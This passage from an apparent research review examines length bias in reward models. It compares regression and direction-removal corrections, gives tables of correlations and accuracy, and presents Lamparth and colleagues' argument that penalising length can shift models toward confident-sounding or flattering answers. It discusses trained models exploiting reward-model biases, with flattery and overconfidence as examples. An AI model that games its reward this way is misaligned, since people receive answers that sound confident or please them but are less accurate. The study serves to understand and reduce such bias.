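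Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to select training data. Two reward models from 2024, FsfairX and a version of GRM, each scored five responses per prompt, and the researchers trained chatbots on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The correction raised the length-controlled win rates of the Llama 3 chatbots by about 9.5 points and those of the Gemma 2 chatbots by about 7. These gains are more persuasive than the benchmark scores because they come from choosing among responses to the same prompt.

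### The correction overshoots within prompts

The same correction had a different effect on newer reward models. When Fein and colleagues applied it to their five models, it nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Removing a direction from the models' internal states reduced the within-prompt figure to 0.035. They estimated that direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 other AlpacaEval prompts.

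The table gives the within-prompt correlations after each correction. It also shows how often the highest-scoring of 64 sampled solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, regression | AlpacaEval correlation, direction removed | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy, regression | GSM8K accuracy, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.048 | +0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
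| AllenAI, Llama | −0.099 | −0.011 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama | −0.065 | +0.087 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | −0.138 | +0.032 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | −0.228 | +0.041 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The regression overshoots because it fits one curve to responses from all prompts. If prompts with longer responses also have higher scores, the curve is steeper than the relation between length and score within each prompt, so subtracting it takes too many points from the longer responses to a prompt. On GSM8K, the correction instead left all five models favouring longer solutions, by 0.096 on average. This is probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores, so the curve slopes downward and subtracting it adds points to longer solutions.

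This may also explain why the correction helped in Huang and colleagues' training experiment. By the rough estimate given earlier, FsfairX had a within-prompt correlation of about 0.20, so it had a preference for length that the correction could remove. The newer models' correlations start closer to zero, so a correction can more easily make them negative.

Removing the direction had little effect on which solutions the newer models picked. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The other four averaged 69.4% before and after. Their remaining dependence on length was apparently too weak to affect best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics.

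On AlpacaEval, the responses picked after removing the direction had an average length-controlled win rate of 51.1% against those picked with the original scores, compared with 49.7% for the regression. The AllenAI model was an exception, since both methods made its picks worse, with win rates of 46.2% after removing the direction and 48.7% after the regression. Removing the direction had brought the model's within-prompt correlation with length almost to zero, so either the model's mild preference for shorter responses was useful or the direction also carried information about quality.

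The comparison between the two methods is not entirely even, and Fein and colleagues invented one of them. They estimated the direction from long and short responses to the same prompts, while the regression used scores pooled across prompts. A regression on scores with each prompt's average subtracted would be a fairer comparison and might avoid most of the overshoot.

### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

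Even a correction that works within prompts could cause harm during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising one feature can push a language model toward other features the reward model favours, such as sounding confident.

Their argument can be put in terms of a reward model that adds up three features: length, expressed confidence and real quality. Reinforcement learning shifts a language model toward responses with a higher total. If the features follow bell curves, removing length from the total changes the averages after training as follows:

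change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, and the covariances are across the original model's responses. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the original model's longer responses tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. It also makes responses sound more confident if the original model's shorter responses sound more confident.

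A benchmark made of other models' responses does not contain these covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can therefore produce the same benchmark results in several cases but improve one language model and harm another. Measuring quality and the other features in the trained model's own responses would distinguish these cases, but knowing the exact quality of every benchmark response would not. By this argument, whether a reward for length does harm depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

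Some evidence suggests that the features are connected in practice. Hedging makes a response longer, and reward models tend to give it lower scores. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with an expression of uncertainty, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

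To test the argument, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using scores from the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times. They then measured the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for written answers to factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
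|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The largest penalty shortened responses by 17% and lowered accuracy on written answers by 15 points. Training without a penalty left accuracy at its original level, so the penalty caused the loss. The penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in when a user questioned its answer.

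It's less clear that the pressure moved to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the 19 points came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. The penalty may instead have damaged the model's written answers. The stable MMLU score doesn't rule this out, because that test required only a single-letter answer. The four runs with the largest penalty also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether reward scores came to depend more on confidence, and that they used only one reward model, one language model and one training dataset.

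They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None was published with enough information about the trained models' other behaviour to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

There does not seem to be a published reply yet. The closest thing to counter-evidence is older. Huang and colleagues tested their chatbots on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Training on uncorrected scores lowered the average result, and the length correction recovered part of the loss. This is the opposite of what happened on TriviaQA, but the average could hide a fall on one benchmark, and none of the eight measured stated confidence.
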